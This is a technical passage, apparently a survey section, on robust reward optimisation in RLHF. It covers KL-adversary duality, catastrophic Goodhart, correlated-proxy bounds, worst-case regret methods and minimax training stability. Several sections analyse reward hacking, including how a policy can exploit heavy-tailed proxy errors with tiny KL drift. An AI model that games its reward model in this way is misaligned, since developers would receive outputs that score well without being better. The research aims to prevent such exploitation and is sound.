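Fix a prompt, and let Δ(y) be the amount that an adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. A negative Δ raises the reward. Let π_Δ be the policy proportional to π0 · exp(Δ/β). The same algebra as in the Gibbs step gives

E_π[Δ] − β · ln E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] = β · KL(π‖π0) − β · KL(π‖π_Δ).

The last term disappears when π_Δ equals π. Therefore

β · KL(π‖π0) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β · ln E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] },

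and the adversary reaches the maximum with Δ = β · ln(π/π0), plus any constant. Substituting this into the standard objective gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β · ln E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] }.

Maximising the penalised reward is thus the same as maximising the worst case over edited rewards, where the last term penalises the adversary's edits. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove this for KL and a wider family of divergences. Their weight on the policy penalty is 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty. Their constrained version replaces the penalty on edits with the constraint E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

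PPO's penalties for drifting from the reference policy π0 add up to β · ln(π/π0) over a response. This is exactly the amount an adversary would subtract from the reward to hurt the policy most, so PPO with these penalties already trains on a worst-case reward.

For the ideal policy, π0 · exp(r/β)/Z with normalising constant Z, this edit is Δ = r − β · ln Z, so the edited reward r − Δ is β · ln Z for every response. The adversary's edit thus makes all responses equally good, as expected in game theory at an equilibrium where a player mixes several actions.

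Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. In some cases, the reference policy chooses each action half the time. In the following numbers, the actions are treated as responses.

| β | Probability of the better response | Its edited reward | Edited reward of the other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.574 | 1.1 − 0.139 = 0.961 | 0.8 + 0.161 = 0.961 |
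| 0.1 | 0.953 | 1.1 − 0.064 = 1.036 | 0.8 + 0.236 = 1.036 |

At β = 0.1 the policy's average reward is 1.086 and its KL divergence is 0.502, so the penalised reward is also 1.036. Under the constraint, the adversary can cut the reward for one response only if it raises the reward for the other. In a small grid world, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the adversary likewise lowered the reward for stepping towards the goal and raised it for stepping towards water. They did not test language models.

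### Errors that the penalty covers

Suppose the true reward is r − X, where X(y) is how much the reward model overrates response y. Setting Δ = X in the duality formula gives a guarantee for every policy:

E_π[r − X] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) − β · ln E_π0[exp(X/β)].

The last term measures how much of the error the penalty does not cover. If the reward model overrates a set of responses by b and scores the rest correctly, and π0 gives the set a total probability p, the term is β · ln(1 − p + p · exp(b/β)). It stays small until b approaches β · ln(1/p), and then grows at about the same rate as b.

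For a response with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under π0 (roughly 100 tokens at one nat each) and β = 0.05, this threshold is 5 points, so the penalty can offset a large error on a single unlikely response. It protects much less against errors on common features. If 8 per cent of π0's responses are lists, the threshold is only 0.13 points. If the reward model overrates every list by 0.5, the last term is 0.37, so the penalty offsets about a quarter of the error. Whole ensembles made errors of this kind when they overrated lists and long answers.

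The guarantee also covers only the absolute level of the true reward, not the gain over π0. Under the adversary's best edit, all responses are equally good, so the reference policy would score as well as the trained one.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this objective also equals a worst case over a set of rewards, but they write that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by using a KL penalty with a uniform π0. With n possible responses, the two objectives differ only by the constant β · ln n, so they have the same best policy, but the constant changes the ambiguity set. The unedited reward satisfies the KL version's constraint with equality but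 violates the entropy version's constraint, Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1, which lacks the division by n.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee gives no finite bound when X has a heavy upper tail, because E_π0[exp(X/β)] is then infinite for every β, as with the heavy-tailed losses that Hu and Hong studied. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL divergence cannot by itself limit the average proxy reward when that reward is heavy-tailed under π0. For any number M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

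Their construction moves a little probability onto responses that score above a high threshold t. Suppose π0 produces a score above t with probability 1/t³. Raising that probability to 10/t adds about 15 points to the average reward, while the KL divergence from π0 is 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.0024 at t = 100,000. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, raising the probability to 10/t gives a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. If the true quality has a light tail, a policy so close to π0 can't be much better than π0, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

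Light-tailed errors X do no such harm if they are independent of true quality V. The optimal policy is proportional to π0 exp((V + X)/β), and the exponential splits into a factor for V and a factor for X. If both factors have finite averages, V has the same distribution as if the policy had been trained on V alone. Lowering β raises true quality without limit if π0 can produce responses of unlimited quality.

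This argument can fail when the error X is not independent of the quality V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1, and X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses with V between −1 and 1, but zero for all others. The proxy is unbiased at every quality level and has light tails, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores finds overrated, ordinary responses instead of excellent ones. As the threshold rises, the quality of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses near V = 1 need the least error to pass. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed.

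They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, but its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.026 points of reward and incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.67 points, so using the sequence would lower the PPO objective. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

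Kwa and colleagues also note that the low-divergence policies are only some of the high-scoring ones, so training may not find them. They worry more about training methods that adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, since the policy can then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. GRPO's standardisation similarly caps each advantage at √(n − 1) within a group of n responses, but it still favours the response with the extreme score.

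### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a different ambiguity set. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation c > 0 (written r in the paper) over the reference policy π0's responses. On responses that π0 never gives, the two rewards may differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as training on such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy.

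Let z be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π0, and let m = E_π[z] be the policy's gain on it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · (m − √(1 − c²) · √χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π0, and the unit for the gain is the true reward's standard deviation under π0. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ².

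A chi-squared penalty grows much faster than a KL penalty when the policy favours responses that π0 rarely gives. In the heavy-tailed example at t = 1,000, the policy's KL divergence is 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. As in the bound for chi-squared sets of prompts, moving from π0 to the policy can change a reward's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under π0. A small chi-squared divergence therefore rules out catastrophic Goodhart whenever the reward has finite variance under π0.

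In tasks with many steps, ORPO compares the distributions of situations and actions that the trained policy and the reference policy reach. In a blood-glucose simulator, a policy whose individual insulin doses stayed close to the reference still produced dangerous glucose levels. PPO cannot compute the divergence between these distributions directly, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and its output is used to estimate their probability ratio. For single-turn text, the comparison reduces to the probabilities of whole responses, which the models already compute.

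Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments: a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the glucose simulator, a tomato-watering grid world and a language model. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

| Penalty | Median true reward, language model | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
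| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | – |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the clearer benefit of chi-squared is that its results varied less. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer cannot observe.

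### The full worst case over correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound holds for every reward in the set, but it isn't the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the adversary's problem exactly. They use one Lagrange multiplier each for the mean, variance and correlation of the true reward, though a geometric argument gives the same answer.

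Standardise the true reward in the same way as the proxy. Every reward with correlation c then has the form

c · z + √(1 − c²) · e,

where e has mean 0 and variance 1 under π0 and no correlation with z. The adversary can choose only e. Let L = π/π0, so that E_π[e] = E_π0[(L − 1) · e]. The part of L − 1 that z explains is m · z, and e is uncorrelated with it, so only the remainder, L − 1 − m · z, affects E_π[e]. This remainder has a variance of χ² − m² under π0. The adversary does most damage by making e point exactly the opposite way, which gives

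worst-case gain = c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²).

If the true reward belongs to the set, π's gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least this large. The formula requires π to give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under π0. Otherwise, the adversary can assign such responses arbitrarily low rewards without changing the correlation. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so the condition holds formally, but π/π0 can still be very large.

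In each round, Liu and colleagues estimate m and χ² and run PPO on a reward proportional, up to a constant, to the adversary's choice:

z − (√(1 − c²)/c) · (π/π0 − m · z)/√(χ² − m²).

The exact worst case is never below Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but for m > 0 both are positive only when m exceeds √(1 − c²) · √χ², so the exact solution certifies no improvement that the older bound misses. If proxy scores are normal under π0 and the policy has the usual closed form, the two bounds certify a gain only up to a drift of about 0.17 nats when the correlation c is 0.4, and about 1.4 nats when it is 0.9. The PPO policies in the PET experiments drifted by 9 nats or more.

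Among policies with the same gain on the proxy, both objectives are highest for the one with the smallest chi-squared divergence. With exact optimisation over all policies, ORPO with a well-chosen coefficient could therefore reach the same policy as the max-min method. Differences between the two methods' experimental results must come from the choice of coefficient, estimation errors or imperfect training.

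The correlation is hard to know because measuring it requires the true reward. For language models, it is computed over prompts and responses together, so arbitrary offsets in reward between prompts can change it without affecting the choice between responses to the same prompt.

### Worst-case returns

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments. Their language-model experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy reward model with 70 million and a "true" reward model with 8 billion. They compared their method with ORPO and with ORPO*, which trains the discriminator more thoroughly. With the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4, about the loss from random guessing. With more discriminator updates, the loss fell below 0.2. A linear version of the max-min method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features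 and lets the adversary choose the weights.

The table shows estimated worst-case returns, measured in standard deviations of the reward under π0. Higher values are better. The estimates exclude situations that the method identified as never occurring under π0.

| Environment | Assumed correlation | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
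| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-min has the best worst case in four of the five environments. In the fifth, the tomato task, ORPO* has a better worst case, though max-min spends less time in situations that π0 never encounters. Including those situations in the worst case would put max-min ahead only if the adversary could set their reward below about −13,500 standard deviations.

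Every number in the table is negative. The reference policy scores exactly 0, since m and χ² are both zero when π = π0, so by the method's own criterion it would have been better to leave the policy untrained in all five environments. An exact solver could not return a policy that scores below 0, so these runs did not come close to solving the max-min problem.

The language-model results also depend on which score matters.

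| Method | True reward | Gain over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.51 ± 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Max-min | 16.32 ± 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Mean of five reward models | 16.12 ± 0.08 | 0.15 |

ORPO gained more true reward, while max-min did better in the worst case. Each method did better on the measure used to tune it. Liu and colleagues chose max-min's assumed correlation for the best worst-case return, whereas ORPO is usually tuned using the true reward. Max-min's results are also sensitive to the assumed correlation. In the traffic task, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the worst-case return from −268 to −6,168.

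The standardised language-model figures are inconsistent as well. The reported worst cases and proxy gains imply that √χ² is about 2.4 for ORPO and 1.0 for max-min, but the reported true rewards are 8.3 and 5.4 standard deviations above the reference policy's. Both gains exceed √χ², the largest change possible, so either the standardisation or the divergence estimate must be wrong. The raw true rewards depend on neither, and they favour ORPO.

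## Worst-case value and worst-case regret compared

In the language-model test with correlated rewards, max-min training had the better worst case but gained less true reward. Critics of worst-case optimisation say it is too cautious in general. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage responded to Abraham Wald's worst-case criterion by proposing to minimise regret, the gap between a decision's result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

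Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of the difference. A learner must guess either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. The data are either always 0.1, or 0 and 1 with equal probability. The guess 0.3 has an average loss of 0.04 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, while 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst-case loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 in the second case but raises it by 0.21 in the first. Regret subtracts the unavoidable loss, which is most of the loss in the second case, so minimising the worst-case regret selects 0.3.

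*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to uncertain rewards. Its method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), compares the policy with the best policy under the same altered reward.

### A limited amount of reward to change

Wang and colleagues define the ambiguity set as a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward model, rather than a KL ball. The distance between two reward models on a prompt is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores over all possible responses. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so only the average reward under the adversary's distribution matters. The set therefore reduces to an ℓ1 ball, in which the adversary may add Δ_i to the proxy reward r̂_i of each response, provided that the absolute changes sum to at most a budget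 δ. A KL ball around a single reward model would contain only that model, so the KL methods need an ensemble or a Bayesian head.

An adversary that minimises value spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most likely response, so

worst-case value = Σ π_i · r̂_i − δ · max π_i.

An adversary that maximises regret can always do its worst by raising the reward of one response that the policy underuses:

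worst-case regret = δ + max over i of (r̂_i − δ · π_i) − Σ π_i · r̂_i.

Take three responses with proxy rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and a budget of 0.5.

| Policy | Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the proxy | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Best worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

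The policy with the best worst-case value has higher worst-case regret than the policy that trusts the proxy. The first policy splits its probability evenly across responses because its penalty depends only on the largest probability, not on which response receives it.

### The water-filling rule

The regret solution uses a threshold t. Every response except the top one gets probability (r̂_i − t)/δ if its reward r̂_i is above t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the remaining probability. In the example, t is 0.65, so the second response gets (0.8 − 0.65)/0.5 = 0.3.

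Lowering the threshold t protects against more rivals but moves probability away from the top response. The threshold therefore falls only while two conditions hold. First, the amounts by which rewards exceed t must sum to at most δ, or the probabilities would sum to more than 1. Second, the gaps between the top reward and the other rewards above t must sum to at most δ, or the loss from moving probability would exceed the gain from protection.

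In the example, the optimal policy under both criteria maximises the proxy reward until the budget reaches 0.2, the gap between the two best responses. Just above 0.2, the policy with the best worst-case value jumps to an even split, while the policy with the lowest worst-case regret starts to shift probability gradually.

The contrast is greater with one good response and several bad ones. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a budget of 1.5, maximising worst-case value gives every response a probability of 0.25 and an average proxy reward of 0.25. Minimising worst-case regret keeps all the probability on the good response. (Wang and colleagues state that the regret policy covers every response once δ exceeds the summed heights above the lowest reward. This example is an exception, because the summed gaps below the top reward, 3, exceed the budget.)

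### If the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy whenever the proxy ranks the responses to a prompt correctly, even if its scores are wrong. They prove this by showing that, for every k, the regret policy gives the k highest-ranked responses at least as much total probability as the worst-case-value policy does. In the example, it gives the first response 0.2 more probability and the second 0.2 less, so its advantage in true reward is 0.2 · (t₁ − t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the true rewards of the two responses.

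But a policy that maximises only the proxy reward puts all its probability on the first response, and no policy can get a higher reward if the proxy's ranking is correct. Ordinary training is therefore preferable to both robust objectives under the same assumption that makes regret preferable to worst-case value.

Robustness helps when the proxy's ranking is wrong, and the order of the three policies can then reverse. Suppose the proxy overrates the first response by 0.5, so that the true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The expected true reward is then 0.65 for the worst-case-value policy, 0.59 for the regret policy and 0.50 for the proxy's favourite. Minimising worst-case regret is a compromise between trusting the proxy's ranking and ignoring it. Which criterion does better depends on how often the proxy's top choices are wrong, and over-optimisation makes such errors more common.

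A second theoretical comparison doesn't assume a correct ranking. For worst-case value, Wang and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best policy by that policy's exposure, which is the largest ratio of the probability it gives a response to that response's share of the preference data. For regret, the bound uses differences between the best policy's probabilities and those of its plausible rivals, so any exposure they share cancels. This can make the regret bound the smaller of the two, but it can also be larger if a plausible rival concentrates on responses that are rare in the data.

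### Regret can be too bold

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) objects that minimising regret can produce more optimistic decisions than using no robustness at all. Minimising regret may sacrifice safety in the worst case to avoid missing a gain in the best case.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) shows this with a newsvendor example. Newspapers cost 0.1 each and sell for 2, and the demand distribution is known only to lie within a Wasserstein ball.

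| Criterion | Newspapers ordered | Worst-case profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated demand only | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case value | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Maximising the worst-case profit raises it by only 0.21 and increases the worst-case regret by 2.75. Minimising worst-case regret leads to a larger order than the plain estimate suggests and gives the lowest worst-case profit of the three. Fiechtner and Blanchet argue that the larger order is right here because unsold newspapers cost little and missed sales are expensive. With a higher purchase price, the same criterion can become more cautious. They also find that minimising worst-case regret often leaves the decision unchanged. For strictly convex quadratic losses, the decision based on the estimate alone already minimises worst-case regret at every radius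 they consider.

Whether a language model resembles a newsvendor with cheap papers depends on the task. In summarisation, missing an excellent summary is about as bad as writing a mediocre one. When the reward is safety-related, a response that exploits a flaw in it could do far more harm than missing any improvement would.

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where worst-case value is arguably the better criterion. Two models have losses of 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 under one distribution, and 0.9 and 0.4 under another. A third model has zero loss under the first distribution, so both models have their largest regret there. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the first model for its tiny advantage under that distribution.

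### Regret with a KL ball

For an adversary that reweights prompts, regret works well with KL. Let V*(x) be the best achievable value on prompt x. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that if a policy sees which situation it is in, one policy can be the best in every situation, so regret under a mixture is just the average of the separate regrets. The one-parameter dual then applies with the shortfall V* − V as the loss, and the worst-case weights become proportional to

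P(x) · exp((V*(x) − V(x))/λ).

In the earlier example with four prompts, the policy's values were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and a KL adversary with radius 0.1 gave the failed prompt a weight of 0.446. Suppose the best achievable value is 0 on that prompt and 1 on the other three. The policy's regrets, or shortfalls from these best values, are then 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. An adversary with the same radius that maximises expected regret assigns weights of 0.153, 0.258, 0.435 and 0.153, giving the most weight to the third prompt, where the policy can improve most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise show that maximising worst-case value can fail when some situations allow only low returns.

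Regret also removes the arbitrary reward offsets between prompts, because an offset raises V and V* equally.

V* is hard to estimate. With a drift penalty and a fully flexible policy, it equals β · ln E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over responses from π0, but at a small β a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate that average. *DoReMi* (2023), a method for choosing the mix of text for pretraining, uses a substitute that is easier to compute. It weights domains by the excess loss over a small reference model, which measures how much a model could still improve on each domain. A language model also shares its parameters between prompts, so there may be no single policy that reaches V* on all of them. Regret can instead be measured against the best policy the model could learn, but this is harder to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing this kind of worst-case regret is NP-hard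 for a Wasserstein set even with simple piecewise-linear losses, for which worst-case value is tractable.

For uncertain rewards, the advantage of regret mostly disappears under the KL method of Hahami and colleagues, which gives every response its own adversary. With a separate KL ball around each response's reward distribution, let l_i and h_i be the lowest and highest average rewards in the ball. The worst-case regret is

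max over i of (h_i − π_i · (h_i − l_i)) − Σ π_i · l_i.

A typical long response has a tiny probability, so the first term is almost constant if no single response dominates. Minimising regret then amounts to maximising Σ π_i · l_i, which is the worst-case value.

### Budgets and sampled bonuses

Tiny probabilities cause a similar problem for the ℓ1 ball. The policy affects both robust corrections only through the product δ · π_i, which is negligible for long responses at any ordinary budget. Both criteria then reduce to training on the proxy.

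Wang and colleagues therefore make δ proportional to the number of possible responses, n, with a default equivalent to 2.5 points per response. If all rewards lie within 2.5 points of their average, the exact regret policy at that budget gives no response a probability above 2/n, so it would write almost random tokens. The practical algorithm never gets near this solution because it uses only the responses it samples.

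It starts by replacing the maximum over responses with a smooth version, τ · ln Σ exp((r̂_i − δ · π_i)/τ), where τ is a temperature. The smoothing error can be as large as τ · ln n. For 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000, ln n is about 1,500, so at the τ of 2 used in the main runs the guarantee allows an error of about 3,000 reward points. The gradient of the smooth objective is an ordinary policy gradient with a bonus added to each reward. For a group of G responses, the algorithm estimates this bonus as follows:

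1. Divide each response's probability by the group's total to get p_k.
2. Compute u_k = exp((r̂_k − δ̃ · p_k)/τ)/p_k, where δ̃ is the budget for the group, and divide by the sum of the u's to get w_k.
3. Add δ̃ · G · w_k · p_k to the proxy reward.
4. Standardise the new rewards within the group and continue with GRPO.

The size of the bonus depends on how much the sampled probabilities differ. Suppose three sampled responses have rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, with a budget of 7.5 and τ = 2. If they are equally likely, the new rewards are 3.99, 3.50 and 1.81. Standardisation removes nearly all of the change, and the advantages go from 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39 to 0.95, 0.43 and −1.38. If the normalised probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new rewards are 1.45, 2.04 and 1.76. The bonus is then so much larger for less likely responses that the worst response gets a higher new reward than the best.

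The bonus becomes negligible when the responses' probabilities are very unequal. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is e²⁰ times less likely than the most likely one. Twenty extra tokens at one nat each are enough to produce this gap. The response's u is then so large that, at the default group budget of 40, every bonus is below 0.0001 points for rewards that differ by up to eight points. As written, the formula then gives plain GRPO. The bonus would matter more if the code averaged log-probabilities over tokens, but Wang and colleagues describe no such step.

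### A budget that grows with drift

Because the proxy's errors tend to grow with drift, Wang and colleagues increase the budget during training. They justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which follows from the same duality that gives the KL penalty its robust reading. With h(y) as the absolute error of the proxy on response y, it states that for any c > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ c · KL(π‖π0) + c · ln E_π0[exp(h/c)].

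Only the KL term changes as the policy changes. The last term is treated as a constant, and the group budget is set to a base value plus α · KL(π‖π0). The runs used no base value, α = 10 and a KL estimate averaged over 20 updates. The budget therefore starts at zero, so training starts as ordinary GRPO.

The inequality supports the direction of this rule but not its size. It bounds the average error on the policy's own responses, while the budget limits the total error over all possible responses. The last term can also be infinite when the errors are heavy-tailed. A drift-based budget would stay close to zero under the low-divergence exploits that Kwa and colleagues describe.

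### Results and the value-robust baseline

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The proxy was a DeBERTa reward model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, a larger DeBERTa. The table shows gains over the initial policy at the point where each method's gold reward peaked, averaged over five seeds.

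| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and drift-based budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case value (DRO-RLHF) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Wang and colleagues attribute DRO-RLHF's low score to excessive pessimism, but the other columns suggest over-optimisation or a poor update rule. An overly pessimistic policy should drift less and gain less proxy reward. DRO-RLHF matched the best regret method on both, yet gained only about half its gold reward. It also had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than GRPO.

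The update rule is a plausible cause of the poor result. Wang and colleagues do not specify the sampled version of DRO-RLHF. Applying the formula directly would subtract the whole budget from the reward of the most likely response in each group. With a budget of 40 and 16 responses, that response's standardised advantage would be about −3.9 however good it was, and a one-point difference in reward between two of the others would become a difference of only about 0.1 in advantage. Giving the whole regret bonus to one response compresses the reward signal in the same way, and that variant did worse than plain GRPO. Worst-case regret therefore outperforms GRPO only in the version with a smooth bonus and a growing budget, and no run tested worst-case value with these two features.

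The tuning was also unequal. Wang and colleagues searched up to about 40 combinations of budget, temperature and bonus type for the regret method, but report no search for DRO-RLHF, which used a fixed budget. They recommend tuning on held-out prompts scored by the gold model and describe only one held-out set, of 512 prompts, so they probably chose the regret method's settings with the same judge and prompts that produced its final score. All methods also benefited from having their best point selected by gold reward, which a developer could not observe. The table gives no standard error for the regret method's 0.16 lead over GRPO, and a search of this size could account for part of that lead.

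The policy KL coefficient β was zero in every run. Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only limits how far the policy pursues a wrong reward, without correcting the reward. But most developers already use this penalty, so the useful comparison would be with GRPO at a well-chosen β. The omission may matter little for the peak scores, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, and selecting the peak is already a form of early stopping. It matters more for results after the peak, when a developer without a gold model would keep training.

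The training was also small in scale, updating only low-rank adapters for 300 steps on responses of at most 128 tokens. The benefit also depended on the proxy. The fine-tuned proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of comparisons. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2 per cent, the gold curves of PPO, GRPO, DRO-RLHF and the regret method lay close together.

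## How stable worst-case training is

The choice between worst-case value and worst-case regret matters only if training gets close to the chosen solution, and an adversary makes that harder. The adversary's weights can make the policy cycle instead of converging, amplify the noise in its gradient, or pull the policy towards faulty data. In large networks, these weights may also have little lasting effect.

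### Two learners can circle

Take a policy with a single parameter x and two groups of prompts with losses x and −x, so that anything that helps one group hurts the other. Let y be the first group's weight minus the second's. The weighted loss is then xy. The policy moves x to lower it, the adversary moves y to raise it, and they balance at x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same moment,

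x_new = x − η · y and y_new = y + η · x,

then squaring and adding gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²) · (x² + y²).

Each step carries the pair around the balance point and slightly away from it. At η = 0.1, the distance from the balance point grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps if nothing limits y. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves the growth rate in a study of generators trained against a second network. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, and *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the method diverges at every learning rate.

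If the adversary instead responds to the policy's new position, the pair circles the balance point at a roughly constant distance, and its average over time approaches that point. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports that practitioners usually train generative adversarial networks this way. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the average converges at a rate of order 1/T over T steps when the balance point lies inside the allowed range. PPO trainers can't easily use this result, because they keep the latest or best policy, and averaging a network's parameters does not average its behaviour. Optimistic updates, which use the previous gradient to predict the next one, can also help. With small enough steps, they make the pair spiral in towards the balance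 point.

An adversary that solves its problem exactly at each step keeps no state between steps. With a fixed λ and equal nominal weights, the KL adversary's weights are proportional to exp(±x/λ), which gives y = tanh(x/λ). This always has the same sign as x, so the policy's step always points towards zero, and x converges if η is below 2λ. With a larger η, x ends up jumping back and forth across zero, so a stronger adversary (smaller λ) requires a smaller learning rate. With a fixed radius of 0.1, y is 0.44 when x is positive and −0.44 when x is negative. Then x never quite settles, but its jumps stay small and shrink with the learning rate. In general, as *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) explains, solving the inner maximum turns the game into ordinary gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

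Training oscillates again when the adversary learns over time. If the adversary multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · loss) after every step, the weight of the group with the higher loss keeps growing relative to the other's until its loss drops below the other's. By then the policy has overshot. Ramesh and colleagues saw something similar on language models, where nearly all the weight jumped from one worst task to the next. Prompt-GDRO exponentiates a moving average of the losses, so old losses count for less. In the two-group game with Prompt-GDRO's settings and a policy step of 0.1, the oscillation shrinks by about 6 per cent per step near the balance point.

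An adversary that is itself a neural network is harder to analyse. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies networks whose outputs play a game like this one. From suitable starting points and with very small steps, training keeps cycling without converging. It can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the game, because a network's own gradient vanishes there.

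Two-timescale methods let the adversary learn much faster than the policy, so the adversary stays close to its best response. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, show that this finds stationary points of the worst-case loss, where the gradient is close to zero. The loss may be non-convex in the policy's parameters, but it must be concave in the adversary's variables, which must lie in a bounded convex set. Weights in a KL ball satisfy these conditions, since the loss is linear in them.

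The guaranteed convergence rates are slow. With noisy gradients, the 2019 analysis needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ gradient evaluations to reach accuracy ε, so halving ε takes 256 times as many. If the adversary's problem is strongly concave, the number falls to the order of κ³/ε⁴, where κ is a condition number. A KL penalty makes the problem strongly concave, but κ grows as λ shrinks, and the analysis assumes a smoothness that fails where weights approach zero.

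Stationarity is also a weak guarantee. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) points out that finding the global optimum of a general non-convex game is NP-hard, which is why theorists settle for stationarity. A policy that almost never solves the prompts the adversary chooses has a gradient close to zero on them, so it can be nearly stationary and still perform terribly in the worst case.

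### How many prompts still count

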